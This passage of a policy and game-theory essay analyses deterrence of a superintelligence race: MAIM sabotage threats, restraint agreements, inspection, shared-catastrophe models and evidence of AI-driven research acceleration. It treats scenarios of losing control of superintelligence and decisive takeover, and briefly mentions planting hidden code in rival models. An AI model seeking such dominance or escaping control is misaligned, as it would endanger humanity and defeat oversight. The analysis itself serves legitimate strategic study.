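Hendrycks suggests drawing the line at thousands of AI systems doing fully automated research. He expects that stage to last months and to be visible to other states. In their reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no one has tested how destructive it would have to be. Delaney gives the example of Russian pilots flying near NATO territory. They don't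 know exactly what would get them shot down, but they would probably be bolder if they knew that nothing would. States could also use minor sabotage to warn a country that it was getting close to the line.

But a vague line leaves room for warnings only if events move slowly enough. Abecassis calls fully automated research the last point at which a state could react, and notes that some people expect it to lead to superintelligence too quickly for a response. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections for this step range from months to years. Delaney thinks MAIM works best in the middle of this range. If progress is too fast, China may not notice in time, and if it is too slow, the United States may never get far enough ahead to dominate anyone.

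Abecassis would rather draw the line much earlier, for example at making advanced chips or concentrating large numbers of them in data centres. States could monitor these activities more easily and would have more time to respond, but they would have to wait longer for some of AI's benefits. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that states could add earlier lines if automated research proved too close to superintelligence.

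### Acting on poor information

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI can't be counted like planes or missiles and that tests of its capabilities are often wrong. Two countries could therefore disagree about which was ahead, and both might expect to win a war. A country might also enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already compromised its systems in a cyberattack.

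Mazarr and his RAND colleagues fear that MAIM would lead each side to watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, creating "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence would create this fear, and that agreed escalation ladders and better monitoring would reduce it. That is a fair reply about the fear, but a government committed to attacking on suspicion is more likely to turn a false alarm into a war.

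We can use the running payoffs to estimate how sure B should be that A is cheating before it attacks. Suppose B must either attack now or lose its chance, and ignore for now any other harm the attack does to B. If A is breaking out, sabotage gains B 0.45, with σ = 0.5 and q = 0.9 as before. If A is keeping the agreement, an attack replaces mutual restraint with a race, and B loses 2. B should therefore attack only if it is more than about 82% sure that A is cheating, and any other harm from the attack would raise that threshold. If domination is worth −8 to B, the threshold drops to 33%. Greater fear of domination therefore makes B's threat more believable, but it also makes B more likely to attack a country that has kept the agreement.

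Inspections could provide better evidence, and Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states can use the threat of sabotage to demand them. Abecassis thinks this is circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish activity it can't detect, and it would need inspections to detect it. The state could instead threaten unrelated targets until the other side let inspectors in, but states usually resist blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja expect both sides to prefer inspections to a race that each treats as a national emergency.

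### Dispersed and protected facilities

Mazarr doubts that either country could carry out the threat at the necessary scale. He and his RAND colleagues concluded that, without nuclear weapons, neither could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland. They add that a country that reached superintelligence before the attack could prevent it. Wildeford and Delaney also expect training to become easier to spread across several sites or move after an attack.

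Delaney's later essay gives some reasons to think sabotage could still work. Computing power remains concentrated, and the time and money needed to protect it might let China catch up. China might also insert hidden code into American models, or merely claim that it had. American commanders might then hesitate to use those models for military work, which would make it harder to turn better AI into dominance.

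If a country protects its projects against cyberattack and covert sabotage, its rivals may be able to stop them only with missiles. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider that situation dangerously unstable, because the first effective measure would also risk nuclear escalation. This is why MAIM's supporters want states to limit such protection. Delaney suggests that, in practice, this might mean building data centres in remote places, away from military bases and vital civilian infrastructure, and not aiming for the highest level of cybersecurity.

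A data centre that is easier to sabotage may also be easier to steal model weights from. One defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, counted such theft as a kind of sabotage because it narrows the gap between rivals. But terrorists might steal the weights too, and *Superintelligence Strategy* itself calls for keeping dangerous AI out of their hands.

RAND's researchers recommend nearly the opposite. Mazarr, Frelinger and Mueller all favour resilience. Mazarr would disperse, conceal and defend AI facilities so that nobody could gain much by attacking them, and would have the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. If this worked, sabotage could no longer enforce a restraint agreement. Mazarr is willing to give up that means of enforcement because he expects superintelligence to arrive through many small, uneven steps, none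 of which would let one country dominate. Someone who expects a sudden, decisive breakout has more reason to want data centres left vulnerable.

### Escalation between nuclear powers

The country being sabotaged can make threats too. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US nuclear posture review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja use similar American warnings as evidence that ambiguous threats work, but if those warnings deter attacks on the power grid, they might also deter attacks on data centres.

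The two sides also disagree about who would be the aggressor. Rehman and colleagues describe the threat to sabotage another country's AI as "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja apply those words to the attempt at dominance, and regard sabotage as self-defence. They expect governments to accept this view as they understand the danger, just as they came to accept nuclear deterrence, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. Until then, a country whose data centres came under attack would probably see itself as the victim.

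Rendall and colleagues name three risks of an AI race: being overtaken by a rival, losing control of AI, and war. They doubt that war is likely at present. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and many policymakers may dismiss it as science fiction. A government also seems unlikely to attack a nuclear-armed rival to stop work that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might do so again if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. A race would also add to the tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

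Delaney roughly estimates the probability of each step in the argument, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and if it did so, a 60% chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. The chance of all three is therefore about 25%. These are one analyst's judgments, and raising each by ten percentage points would increase the result to 39%.

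A six-month delay also falls far short of a lasting agreement. Delaney thinks that whether such a regime lasted for years would depend on verification.

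## The case that shared catastrophe deters a breakout

Inspection and sabotage depend on the other side acting in time. Fear of a shared catastrophe could deter a breakout even if nobody can respond, because the state breaking out might lose control of its own AI and be ruined by it.

### How dangerous a breakout has to be

Suppose state A breaks out and will become dominant if it keeps control of its AI. With probability p it loses control, and then both states get −D in every later round. If A is so patient that the first round hardly matters, it prefers mutual restraint when

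(1 − p)W − pD ≤ C

With the running values W = 10 and C = 3, deterring A requires p to be at least 7/(10 + D). This threshold is 0.70 if catastrophe is worth 0 (the same as being dominated), about 0.23 if it is worth −20, and about 0.06 if it is worth −100. A breakout raises A's payoff by 7 if A keeps control and lowers it by 3 + D if A doesn't, so a worse catastrophe can deter A at a lower probability.

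A less patient state gives more weight to the T = 5 it collects in the first round, before anything goes wrong. At δ = 0.8, the thresholds rise from 0.70 to 0.75 and from 0.23 to 0.25. Patience therefore helps the agreement here, unlike when success is certain.

The weak point is that p, the chance of catastrophe, depends on how A breaks out. Much of the danger in a race comes from haste, and a state that breaks out in secret while its rival stands still has less reason to hurry. An agreement that stops rivals from rushing therefore also makes it safer to cheat. In Gan's model of inspection, the assumed chance of catastrophe is 20% after an unanswered breakout and 40% in a race. At 20%, catastrophe has to be worth −25 or less to deter a patient state.

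### Restraint as a problem of trust

The calculation so far assumes that A trusts B to keep the agreement. Suppose that p = 0.3 and D = 20, so that a breakout is worth 1 to A and restraint is worth 3. If B is breaking out and A holds back, A will be either dominated or ruined, and can expect −6. If A breaks out too, it can expect −2.5, assuming that the risk of catastrophe stays the same and each side has an even chance of coming first. So A does best by doing whatever B does, and should break out if it puts the chance that B is cheating above about 36%.

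Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, each side prefers to cooperate if the other does, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium even if the game is played only once. Mutual racing is also an equilibrium, and the difficulty is convincing each side that the other will hold back.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race between states to build superintelligence would be a trust dilemma. They begin with two premises that advocates of racing already hold: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care above all about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who accepts both premises should want to avoid the race, but they do not defend the premises themselves.

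Their main reason is that a decisive AI would also be unusually dangerous. An AI that could defeat the great powers' armed forces could destroy the state that built it. It would probably also be harder to control, because a decisive lead would require capabilities to jump too fast for rivals to catch up or intervene, leaving little time to develop methods of control. Methods that worked on earlier systems might also fail on much more capable ones. If this is right, someone who becomes more confident that a breakout would be decisive should also raise their estimate of p.

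Katzke and Futerman add two other dangers. A rival might go to war to stop the project, and the few people in charge of a superintelligence would find a coup much easier, because they would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign states. The risk of a coup gives the public of a democracy a strong reason to oppose a breakout, but it may not deter the people who would order one, since they might expect to be in charge.

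They conclude that verification can be far from perfect, because states that dread a race will tolerate some doubt about each other's compliance. With the numbers above, for instance, if catastrophe is worth −40 instead of −20, A keeps the agreement until it is about 70% sure that B is cheating.

But one of their own examples shows how the agreement could fail. In it, the United States believes there is a 10% chance that it would lose control of a superintelligence it built, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. It regards Chinese dominance as no better than extinction, so it builds the superintelligence, accepting a 10% chance of disaster to avoid a 20% chance. To prevent this, verification would have to lower its estimate of the chance that China cheats to below 10%.

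Treating domination as equal to extinction makes trust harder in the running example too. If both are worth −20, A breaks out once it thinks there is a 16% chance that B is cheating, rather than 36%. The result also depends on states caring mainly about survival, because a state that values dominance at 10 and puts p below 0.23 would break out even if it trusted its rival completely.

### When competing firms slow down together

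Economists have recently begun to model how this problem unfolds over time. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow AI development without government intervention. They think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

In the model, each firm chooses at every moment how fast to develop its AI, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1. The threshold represents the progress of alignment research or of society's preparations. There is no risk of disaster while the more capable firm's AI is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk lasts until the threshold catches up, even if development has paused. Firms are "pacing" when they stay on the threshold by developing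 at speed g.

A firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate β, so if both advance equally, both earn more. Firms discount future profits at rate r.

The results are easiest to follow if the risk of disaster has a constant rate, λ, everywhere above the threshold. If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If a firm's rival will race anyway, racing too adds (1 − g)α to the firm's profit growth. These two values, which are 0.5 and 1 when α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, divide the model into three regions.

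| Rate of disaster (λ) | Equilibria | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing only | The extra profit from racing outweighs the risk even when both race |
| From 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing | Both prefer to pace together, but neither wants to slow down alone |
| Above 1 | Pacing only | A firm in the lead gains by slowing down even if its rival never does |

The middle region is a trust dilemma like the one Katzke and Futerman describe. The upper region exists because the risk depends on the most capable system, so only the leader can lower the risk. A firm that slows down while level with a racing rival gives up profit without making anyone safer.

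Above the upper cutoff, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader that reaches the threshold would do better to stay there at least for a while. In the equilibrium that remains, the follower races until it catches up, and then both pace, even without a threat of punishment.

In the lower two regions, racing forever is a credible punishment, so firms can try grim trigger, in which each firm paces until the other races and then races forever. Fudenberg and Koh prove that when the risk never exceeds the upper cutoff, grim trigger sustains permanent pacing exactly when both firms value pacing at least as much as racing. Unlike in the ordinary repeated game, a firm that cheats never gets a head start, because its rival sees the cheating at once and races too.

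For example, let r = 3 and λ = 0.7. If the firms discount profits at 30% a year, a time unit is ten years and λ corresponds to a 7% annual risk. Per unit of initial profit, pacing forever is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.40 and racing forever is worth 1/(3 − 1 + 0.7) = 0.37. The difference is small but enough to sustain pacing.

It is enough only if the firms start near the threshold. If their AI is already well above it, they would have to pause and forgo growth while still exposed to the risk. With these values, two equal firms would pause only if safety could catch up within about 0.07 time units, or eight months in the example, and would otherwise race. So firms that would be willing to stay at a safe level might still refuse to return to one.

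A higher risk and faster progress in safety both make pacing easier to sustain. Patience also helps if the risk rises as a race goes on, because patient firms care more about the dangerous later stages. But racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as capability can, if the risk rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold.

### When a firm learns of the race too late

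AI firms often use models internally before releasing them, so their rivals may not know how capable the best ones are. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag, L, between developing a model and deploying it. During the lag, the rival can't see the model, and it produces neither profit nor risk.

A firm that starts racing in secret can therefore build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival responds, and the lead then lasts. With the values above, the attempt is worth

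B(L) = 1/2.2 − e^(−2.2L)(1/2.2 − 1/2.7)

B(L) is 0.37, the value of an ordinary race, if there is no lag. It rises towards 0.45, the value of racing while the rival paces forever, as the lag grows. Pacing lasts only while B(L) is no more than 0.40, so L can be at most about 0.20, or about two years if a time unit is ten years. This limit depends heavily on the risk.

| Rate of disaster (λ) | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
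|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | No limit |

At λ = 0.5, a firm is indifferent between pacing and racing, so any head start tempts it to cheat. At λ = 1, fear of disaster deters it from cheating, however long it could race undetected. Between these values, fear of disaster and fear of retaliation both help deter cheating, and more of one makes up for less of the other.

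Outside evaluators could shorten the lag by tracking a firm's internal models. Fudenberg and Koh argue that firms could benefit from committing to such disclosure. Their argument supports Amodei's proposal to give evaluators employee-like access.

However, their result doesn't refute the argument about decisive strategic advantage, because the cheat's lead lasts but never eliminates the rival. With a lag of 0.20, the cheat leads by about 0.1 units of capability. It earns about 10% more than it would if the two were level, and the rival earns about 18% less but can still race. The model shows how shared danger can make retaliation work between lasting competitors, but not that retaliation works when one of them can end the competition.

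### When stopping is final

An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), studies firms that can never resume development once they stop. Such a firm can't threaten to restart, so only the danger itself can persuade its rival to stop. In this model, developing new technology is risky but existing technology is safe, so there is no further danger once development stops.

If each firm immediately sees the other stop, and the risk of continuing eventually outweighs the profit, both will stop at some point. Once the risk is high enough, each firm prefers to stop if its rival has stopped. Either firm can therefore stop first, knowing the other will follow.

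The risk of shared catastrophe can stop a race, but by then the firms may have gone much further than they would like. In one example, a firm whose rival stayed at the starting point would stop at a technology level of about 1.9, after a cumulative 44% chance of disaster. In one equilibrium with two active competitors, both stop only at about 3.5, by which time the cumulative chance of disaster has reached 78%.

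Delays in learning that a rival has stopped make the outcome worse. In another example, two firms would stop immediately if each could see what the other did. Stopping together is worth 10 times their current profit, and racing forever is worth about 1.2 times. But if news of a stop takes more than 15 time units on average to arrive, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. A firm that stopped alone would lose ground to its rival while the danger continued.

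Fifteen time units is a very long delay in this example, since disaster would strike after one unit on average. With faster news, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium. Each still prefers the other to stop first, so they may overshoot the best stopping point. If news travels quickly enough, the expected overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

Fudenberg and Koh also let each firm suspect that its rival will never stop. They call such a rival "crazy", but a firm that didn't believe in the danger would behave the same way. When firms have this suspicion, better transparency can do harm. Suppose each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. If news takes between about 2.3 and 4 time units to arrive, the firms can still coordinate on stopping together, because waiting that long for proof would be too dangerous.

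If news takes between 0.56 and 2.3 units, each firm prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops and every equilibrium ends in disaster. Below 0.56 units, the other firm responds quickly enough to make stopping first worthwhile. A small improvement in inspection could therefore weaken restraint before further improvement restored it. The trust required in this example is low because the firms have so much to gain by stopping. Firms with less to gain would need more trust.

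### Frontrunners and laggards

The country that is ahead may be easier to deter than the one behind. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a frontrunner and a laggard that each decide once whether to pause or race towards superintelligence. A state that races has a better chance of winning, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of the superintelligence and ruins both states. Roussel and colleagues base that figure on surveys of AI researchers.

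Let the value of winning safely be 1, and let c be the cost of catastrophe on the same scale. In the harshest version, a state that loses the race gets 0. Suppose the frontrunner has a modest lead, which gives it a 73.1% chance of winning if both pause. Racing alone would raise this to 92.4%. It prefers to pause alongside a paused rival when

0.731 ≥ 0.924(0.85 − 0.15c)

which means that c must be at least about 0.39. The laggard has only a 26.9% chance if both pause, but racing alone would raise it to 62.2%. It prefers to pause only if c is at least about 2.8. The frontrunner can therefore be content with a pause that the laggard would break, because the pause protects its lead.

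When c is between 2.8 and about 4.3, the states face a trust dilemma in which mutual pausing and mutual racing are both equilibria. Above 4.3, the frontrunner would pause even if the laggard raced, and the laggard would then prefer to pause too. A larger lead makes the laggard harder to restrain. If the capability gap is twice as large and c is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the frontrunner pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard races to overtake it.

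Deterrence depends as much on the size of the prize as on the size of the danger. If the loser of a safe race gets 0.3 instead of 0, the laggard's threshold in the first example falls from 2.8 to about 1.7. The laggard is so hard to deter in that example because it assumes that the winner takes everything.

In this model, "pausing" means developing AI with maximum safety, and one state still wins in the end. That gives the frontrunner a reason to pause that it would lack if an agreement held both states below a fixed ceiling.

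Roussel and colleagues think the conditions for a moratorium may be closer than people assume, though they agree that competition still dominates. As evidence that governments are taking the danger more seriously, they cite open letters from researchers, the 2023 Bletchley summit on AI safety and the national AI safety institutes that followed. These events show growing concern, but they don't show how Washington or Beijing would weigh catastrophe against victory, and the thresholds depend on that weighting.

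### Why shared ruin might not deter anyone

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models two states racing to AGI and finds instead that the size of the catastrophe has no effect on whether they deploy, because each would suffer it whichever of them deployed first.

Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the state that deploys it, deployment costs 10, and there is an 80% chance that the system is safe. If it is unsafe, both states lose 500. The leader's expected payoff is 80 − 100 − 10 = −30. The follower gets no benefit but faces the same risk, so its expected payoff is −100. Each state would rather lead than follow, although deployment leaves both worse off than they would be without AGI.

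The expected loss from catastrophe, 100, is the same whether a state leads or follows, so it cancels when the state compares the two. With these numbers, a state prefers leading to following whenever the prize exceeds 12.5, but deployment is worth its risks only if the prize exceeds 137.5. The paper calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If the loss from catastrophe doubles from 500 to 1,000, the lower limit stays at 12.5 and the upper one rises to 262.5. Greater danger from AGI therefore widens the range of prizes for which states race to deploy it even though deployment isn't worth its risks.

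Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn reach a similarly bleak result for firms in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research paper. Each firm decides once how to compete, and firms may race even though success has a negative expected value. Racing can be rational if staying out would still expose a firm to its rivals' mistakes.

The cancellation assumes that if one state waits, the other will deploy. *Strategic Preemption* concerns a race already under way and treats the rival's acceleration as the default. Under a working agreement, a state that waits might find that nobody deploys. Suppose that outcome is worth 0 and the rival deploys with probability u. Waiting is then worth −100u, so the state prefers it to deploying if u is below 30%. If the loss from catastrophe is 1,000, the limit rises to 65%. A greater danger now strengthens the case for waiting,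 because waiting may avoid the catastrophe.

So the optimistic and pessimistic models are less contradictory than they look. Shared danger can help preserve an agreement while each side still expects the other to keep it, but it does little to stop a race once each side is sure the other will continue.

The models also differ on whether slowing down makes anyone safer. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, a leader that slows down reduces the risk immediately, so it may slow down whatever its rival does. In the suicide-region model, a state that waits leaves its rival to take the same risk. Which model is closer to reality probably depends on how far ahead the leader is. A state two years ahead could slow down and still be in front, but a state a few weeks ahead would soon lose its influence over the most dangerous system.

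This disagreement affects what governments should expect from a limited AI disaster. Roussel and colleagues expect restraint to become more attractive as states grow more afraid of catastrophe. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* predicts that such a "warning shot" would not slow the race, because the winner would still take everything. It recommends changing the payoffs instead, for example by guaranteeing the loser a share of the prize. With equal shares, neither side would gain by deploying first. But a winner with a decisive advantage could refuse to share, so the guarantee would be hard to enforce in the case that matters most.

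### When the two sides disagree about the danger

These calculations become harder when two states estimate the danger differently, because an agreement that relies on fear of catastrophe has to deter whichever state fears it least.

Suppose catastrophe is worth −20, so that a patient state holds back only if it puts p at about 23% or more. State A estimates p at 40% and state B at 10%. B would still break out, although their average estimate of 25% would deter both states if they shared it. B values a breakout at 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 and restraint at only 3. To deter B, catastrophe would have to be worth −60 or less. A's greater fear does not restrain B, and if A has shown that it is too frightened to race, B may feel safer cheating.

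Shared catastrophe is a less reliable deterrent when there are more parties, because every one of them must be worried enough to hold back. If each of five states independently has a 90% chance of being that worried, there is only about a 59% chance that all five are. The most capable parties may also be among the least worried, since a government or firm that considered the danger very high would have had more reason to stay out of frontier AI.

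A state that takes the danger seriously might still break out if it doubts that its rival does. In the earlier example with p = 0.3, A broke out once it thought B was more than 36% likely to be cheating, so it would break out if it believed there was a 40% chance that B dismisses the danger and will cheat. Katzke and Futerman suggest that demonstrating rationality could be enough to build trust. But B would also have to convince A that it considers a breakout dangerous, because a rational state that expects to keep control has little reason to hold back.

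States may also disagree about whose AI is more dangerous. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes a "saviour premium", the extra value of deploying first for a state that thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. If A believes its own AI has an 85% chance of being safe and B's has a 75% chance, and catastrophe would mean a loss of 500, the premium is 0.10 × 500 = 50. That exceeds the deployment cost of 10, so A prefers to deploy first if it is sure that B otherwise will, even if AGI is worth nothing to A.

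Each state can believe this about the other, and the greater the catastrophe they fear, the more urgently each wants to break out first. The paper finds similar reasoning in public statements by the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

Better evidence could bring the estimates closer together. Joint safety research might persuade a confident government that it could not control a superintelligence, or reassure a worried one that its rival understood the problem. But if the research makes AI safer, it also reduces the danger that deters a breakout. With D = 20, a fall in p from 0.3 to 0.2 raises the value of a breakout from 1 to 4, so A no longer prefers restraint, which is worth 3.

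The agreement could survive if restraint became more valuable at the same time. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that pace themselves develop more capable AI as the safety threshold rises, so they too benefit from safety research. In the running example, restraint would have to be worth at least 4 once p had fallen to 0.2. An agreement could provide this by raising its ceiling as safety improved. Under a fixed ceiling, successful safety research would make cheating more attractive without making compliance more rewarding.

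## Whether a breakout would give permanent dominance

A breakout would be decisive only if automated AI research opened a large lead before rivals could catch up and that lead then became lasting power over them. If a government thinks the lead has a 50% chance of opening, and a 50% chance of becoming lasting power if it does, it should set q, the probability that an attempted breakout ends in permanent dominance, at 25%. Researchers have begun to measure the speed of AI research, mostly inside firms, but they have much less data on whether a state could use a lead to dominate others.

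### How AI research feeds back on itself

Better AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when this loop would cause a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress keeps getting faster even if nobody adds researchers or chips. In their simplest calibration, the strength of the loop is the product of three numbers:

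(return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of better algorithms on capability)

Acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1. The return to research compares how fast algorithms improve with how fast research effort grows. Cunningham and colleagues put it at about 1, because both have roughly tripled each year. They estimate the effect of algorithms at about 6.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale, so tripling the efficiency of the algorithms adds about 7 points to a model's score.

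Each extra ECI point would therefore have to raise the productivity of AI research by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual gain at 9% a point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive, which works out to 9% for each of the 16 points. That puts the strength of the loop at a little under 0.6, and they think even this is probably too high, because people overestimate how much AI helps them. But they think the gain per point is rising. Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, another of the paper's economists, wrote in a note for the evaluation nonprofit METR (2026) that they could not rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

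A feedback loop below the threshold can still speed up research a great deal. Suppose each improvement leads to another half as large in the next development cycle. The total, 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, is 2, so feedback has doubled the original improvement. If each improvement is 0.9 times as large as the last, the total is 10 times the original. The total grows without limit only if each improvement is at least as large as the last.

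*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) analyses a similar threshold and shows that a system can cross it before anyone sees progress accelerate, and that progress can be rapid even if the system doesn't cross it. The crossing point depends on how the whole research process works and need not match any particular level of AI capability, which makes it hard to decide where a restraint agreement should set its ceiling.

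### What could stall the loop

The supply of chips is one possible limit on the speed of AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power in 2024 on experiments and 10% on the final training of its models. If AI researchers produce ideas a hundred times as fast but there aren't enough chips to test them any faster, untested ideas will pile up. Some experiments also take weeks to run, no matter how capable the researcher is.

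AI may also speed up only some parts of the work. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of computing power. If AI makes one of them a hundred times as efficient but can't improve the other, the total falls from 100 units to 50.5, so overall efficiency doesn't quite double. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind, in which progress is fast until it reaches a part of the problem that AI can't yet solve.

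In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. Many observers think today's agents reach only the low-hanging fruit, meaning the easy discoveries. If they are right, automated research might produce a burst of these and then slow down.

There is also evidence that many algorithmic improvements help mainly in very large training runs. That would hold back a breakout in a small hidden data centre, which would have too few chips to benefit from the improvements discovered there. It would be less of an obstacle to a state that broke out openly with all the computing power it had accumulated during an agreement.

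### Evidence from inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its AI model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, "leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured. The index tracks who does the work, not how much faster it gets done. As of that report, Anthropic had found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

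Two months later, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved almost twice as fast since October 2025 as before (1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI and saw no convincing sign of a major bottleneck in the coming year, as CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reported. But AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training by itself.

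This is the best evidence that the loop is strengthening, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusions properly.

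Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model told METR they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with a previous model, Claude Mythos 5. By Cunningham and colleagues' rule, a doubling in research productivity would put the loop above the threshold if fewer than about five ECI points separated the two models. But people are poor judges of their own productivity, and finishing tasks faster does not speed up everything else research depends on. Although its staff feel 12 times as productive, the company is improving its models only about twice as fast.

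METR's researchers disagree about how to estimate the speedup in research from the speedup in work. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026) calculated that if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, coding agents must have more than doubled researchers' effective output. Some of his colleagues did not accept the assumptions or the conclusion.

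OpenAI's figures are also uneven. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed alone rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve OpenAI's models. Part of the improvement may have come from researchers changing which tasks they delegated, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

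Researchers who worked on the initial training of GPT-6 Astra said that people came up with all its central ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent. One had no confidence that humans would stay better than AI at coming up with ideas for long.

Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026) reports that by November, mainly because of METR's findings, the *AI 2027* team expected AI to surpass top human experts between September 2027 and September 2028.

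Someone who doubts that AI research will enter runaway acceleration should reconsider if METR repeats its study and finds the pace rising again, particularly at a company whose computing power has not grown faster than before. Evidence that AI had supplied the central ideas for a new model would be another reason to reconsider. Someone who expects runaway acceleration should become less confident if AI does more and more of the work but progress stays at about twice its old pace.

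### How far behind the followers are

Judging by models the public can use, the leader's advantage is small. Stanford HAI (2026) reported that the best models were converging. On a leaderboard where people compare models' answers, Anthropic's best model scored 1,503 in March 2026 and the best from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, scored 1,424. The 79-point gap means people would prefer Anthropic's answer about 61% of the time. In May, Epoch AI estimated that open models, which anyone can download, were about four months behind the frontier.

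These comparisons leave out unreleased models, which matter most in a breakout. Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up at Anthropic from about 1.7 to 1.9. A rival that watched only public models would underestimate Anthropic's lead and how fast it was growing.

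Even an accurate estimate of a state's lead in months can be misleading, because a lead that would hardly matter today could matter a great deal once AI research is automated. Suppose state A automates its AI research four months before state B does, and automation makes research ten times as fast. In those four months, A makes 40 months' worth of ordinary progress. B then automates and improves as fast as A, so it stays four months behind, but that gap now equals more than three years of progress at the old speed.

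A's lead can also disappear if progress reaches a ceiling. Suppose A makes 20 months' worth of ordinary progress in two months and then stalls, and B catches up four months later. A would have to use its lead before then to gain anything permanent.

If the two sides were level under a restraint agreement when A broke out, B's lag would be the time B took to notice and restart. Gan assumed in a model of inspection that a lead of six or twelve months would be decisive, but whether it would be depends on what A could do with it.

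### The case that a lead would become dominance

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that whether one project dominated would largely depend on how quickly AI went from human level to far beyond it. In past technological races between states, the follower was typically a few months to a few years behind, so if the transition took days or weeks, the leader would probably finish before anyone else started. If it took decades, several projects would probably advance together. Bostrom calls one possible outcome a singleton, a world order in which a single decision-making agency at the top can prevent any threat to its supremacy.

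Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* project, argued in a 2019 essay that a slower transition could also produce a decisive advantage. He reasoned that a lead of a given length contains more progress when everything moves faster, as in the example of the four-month lag.

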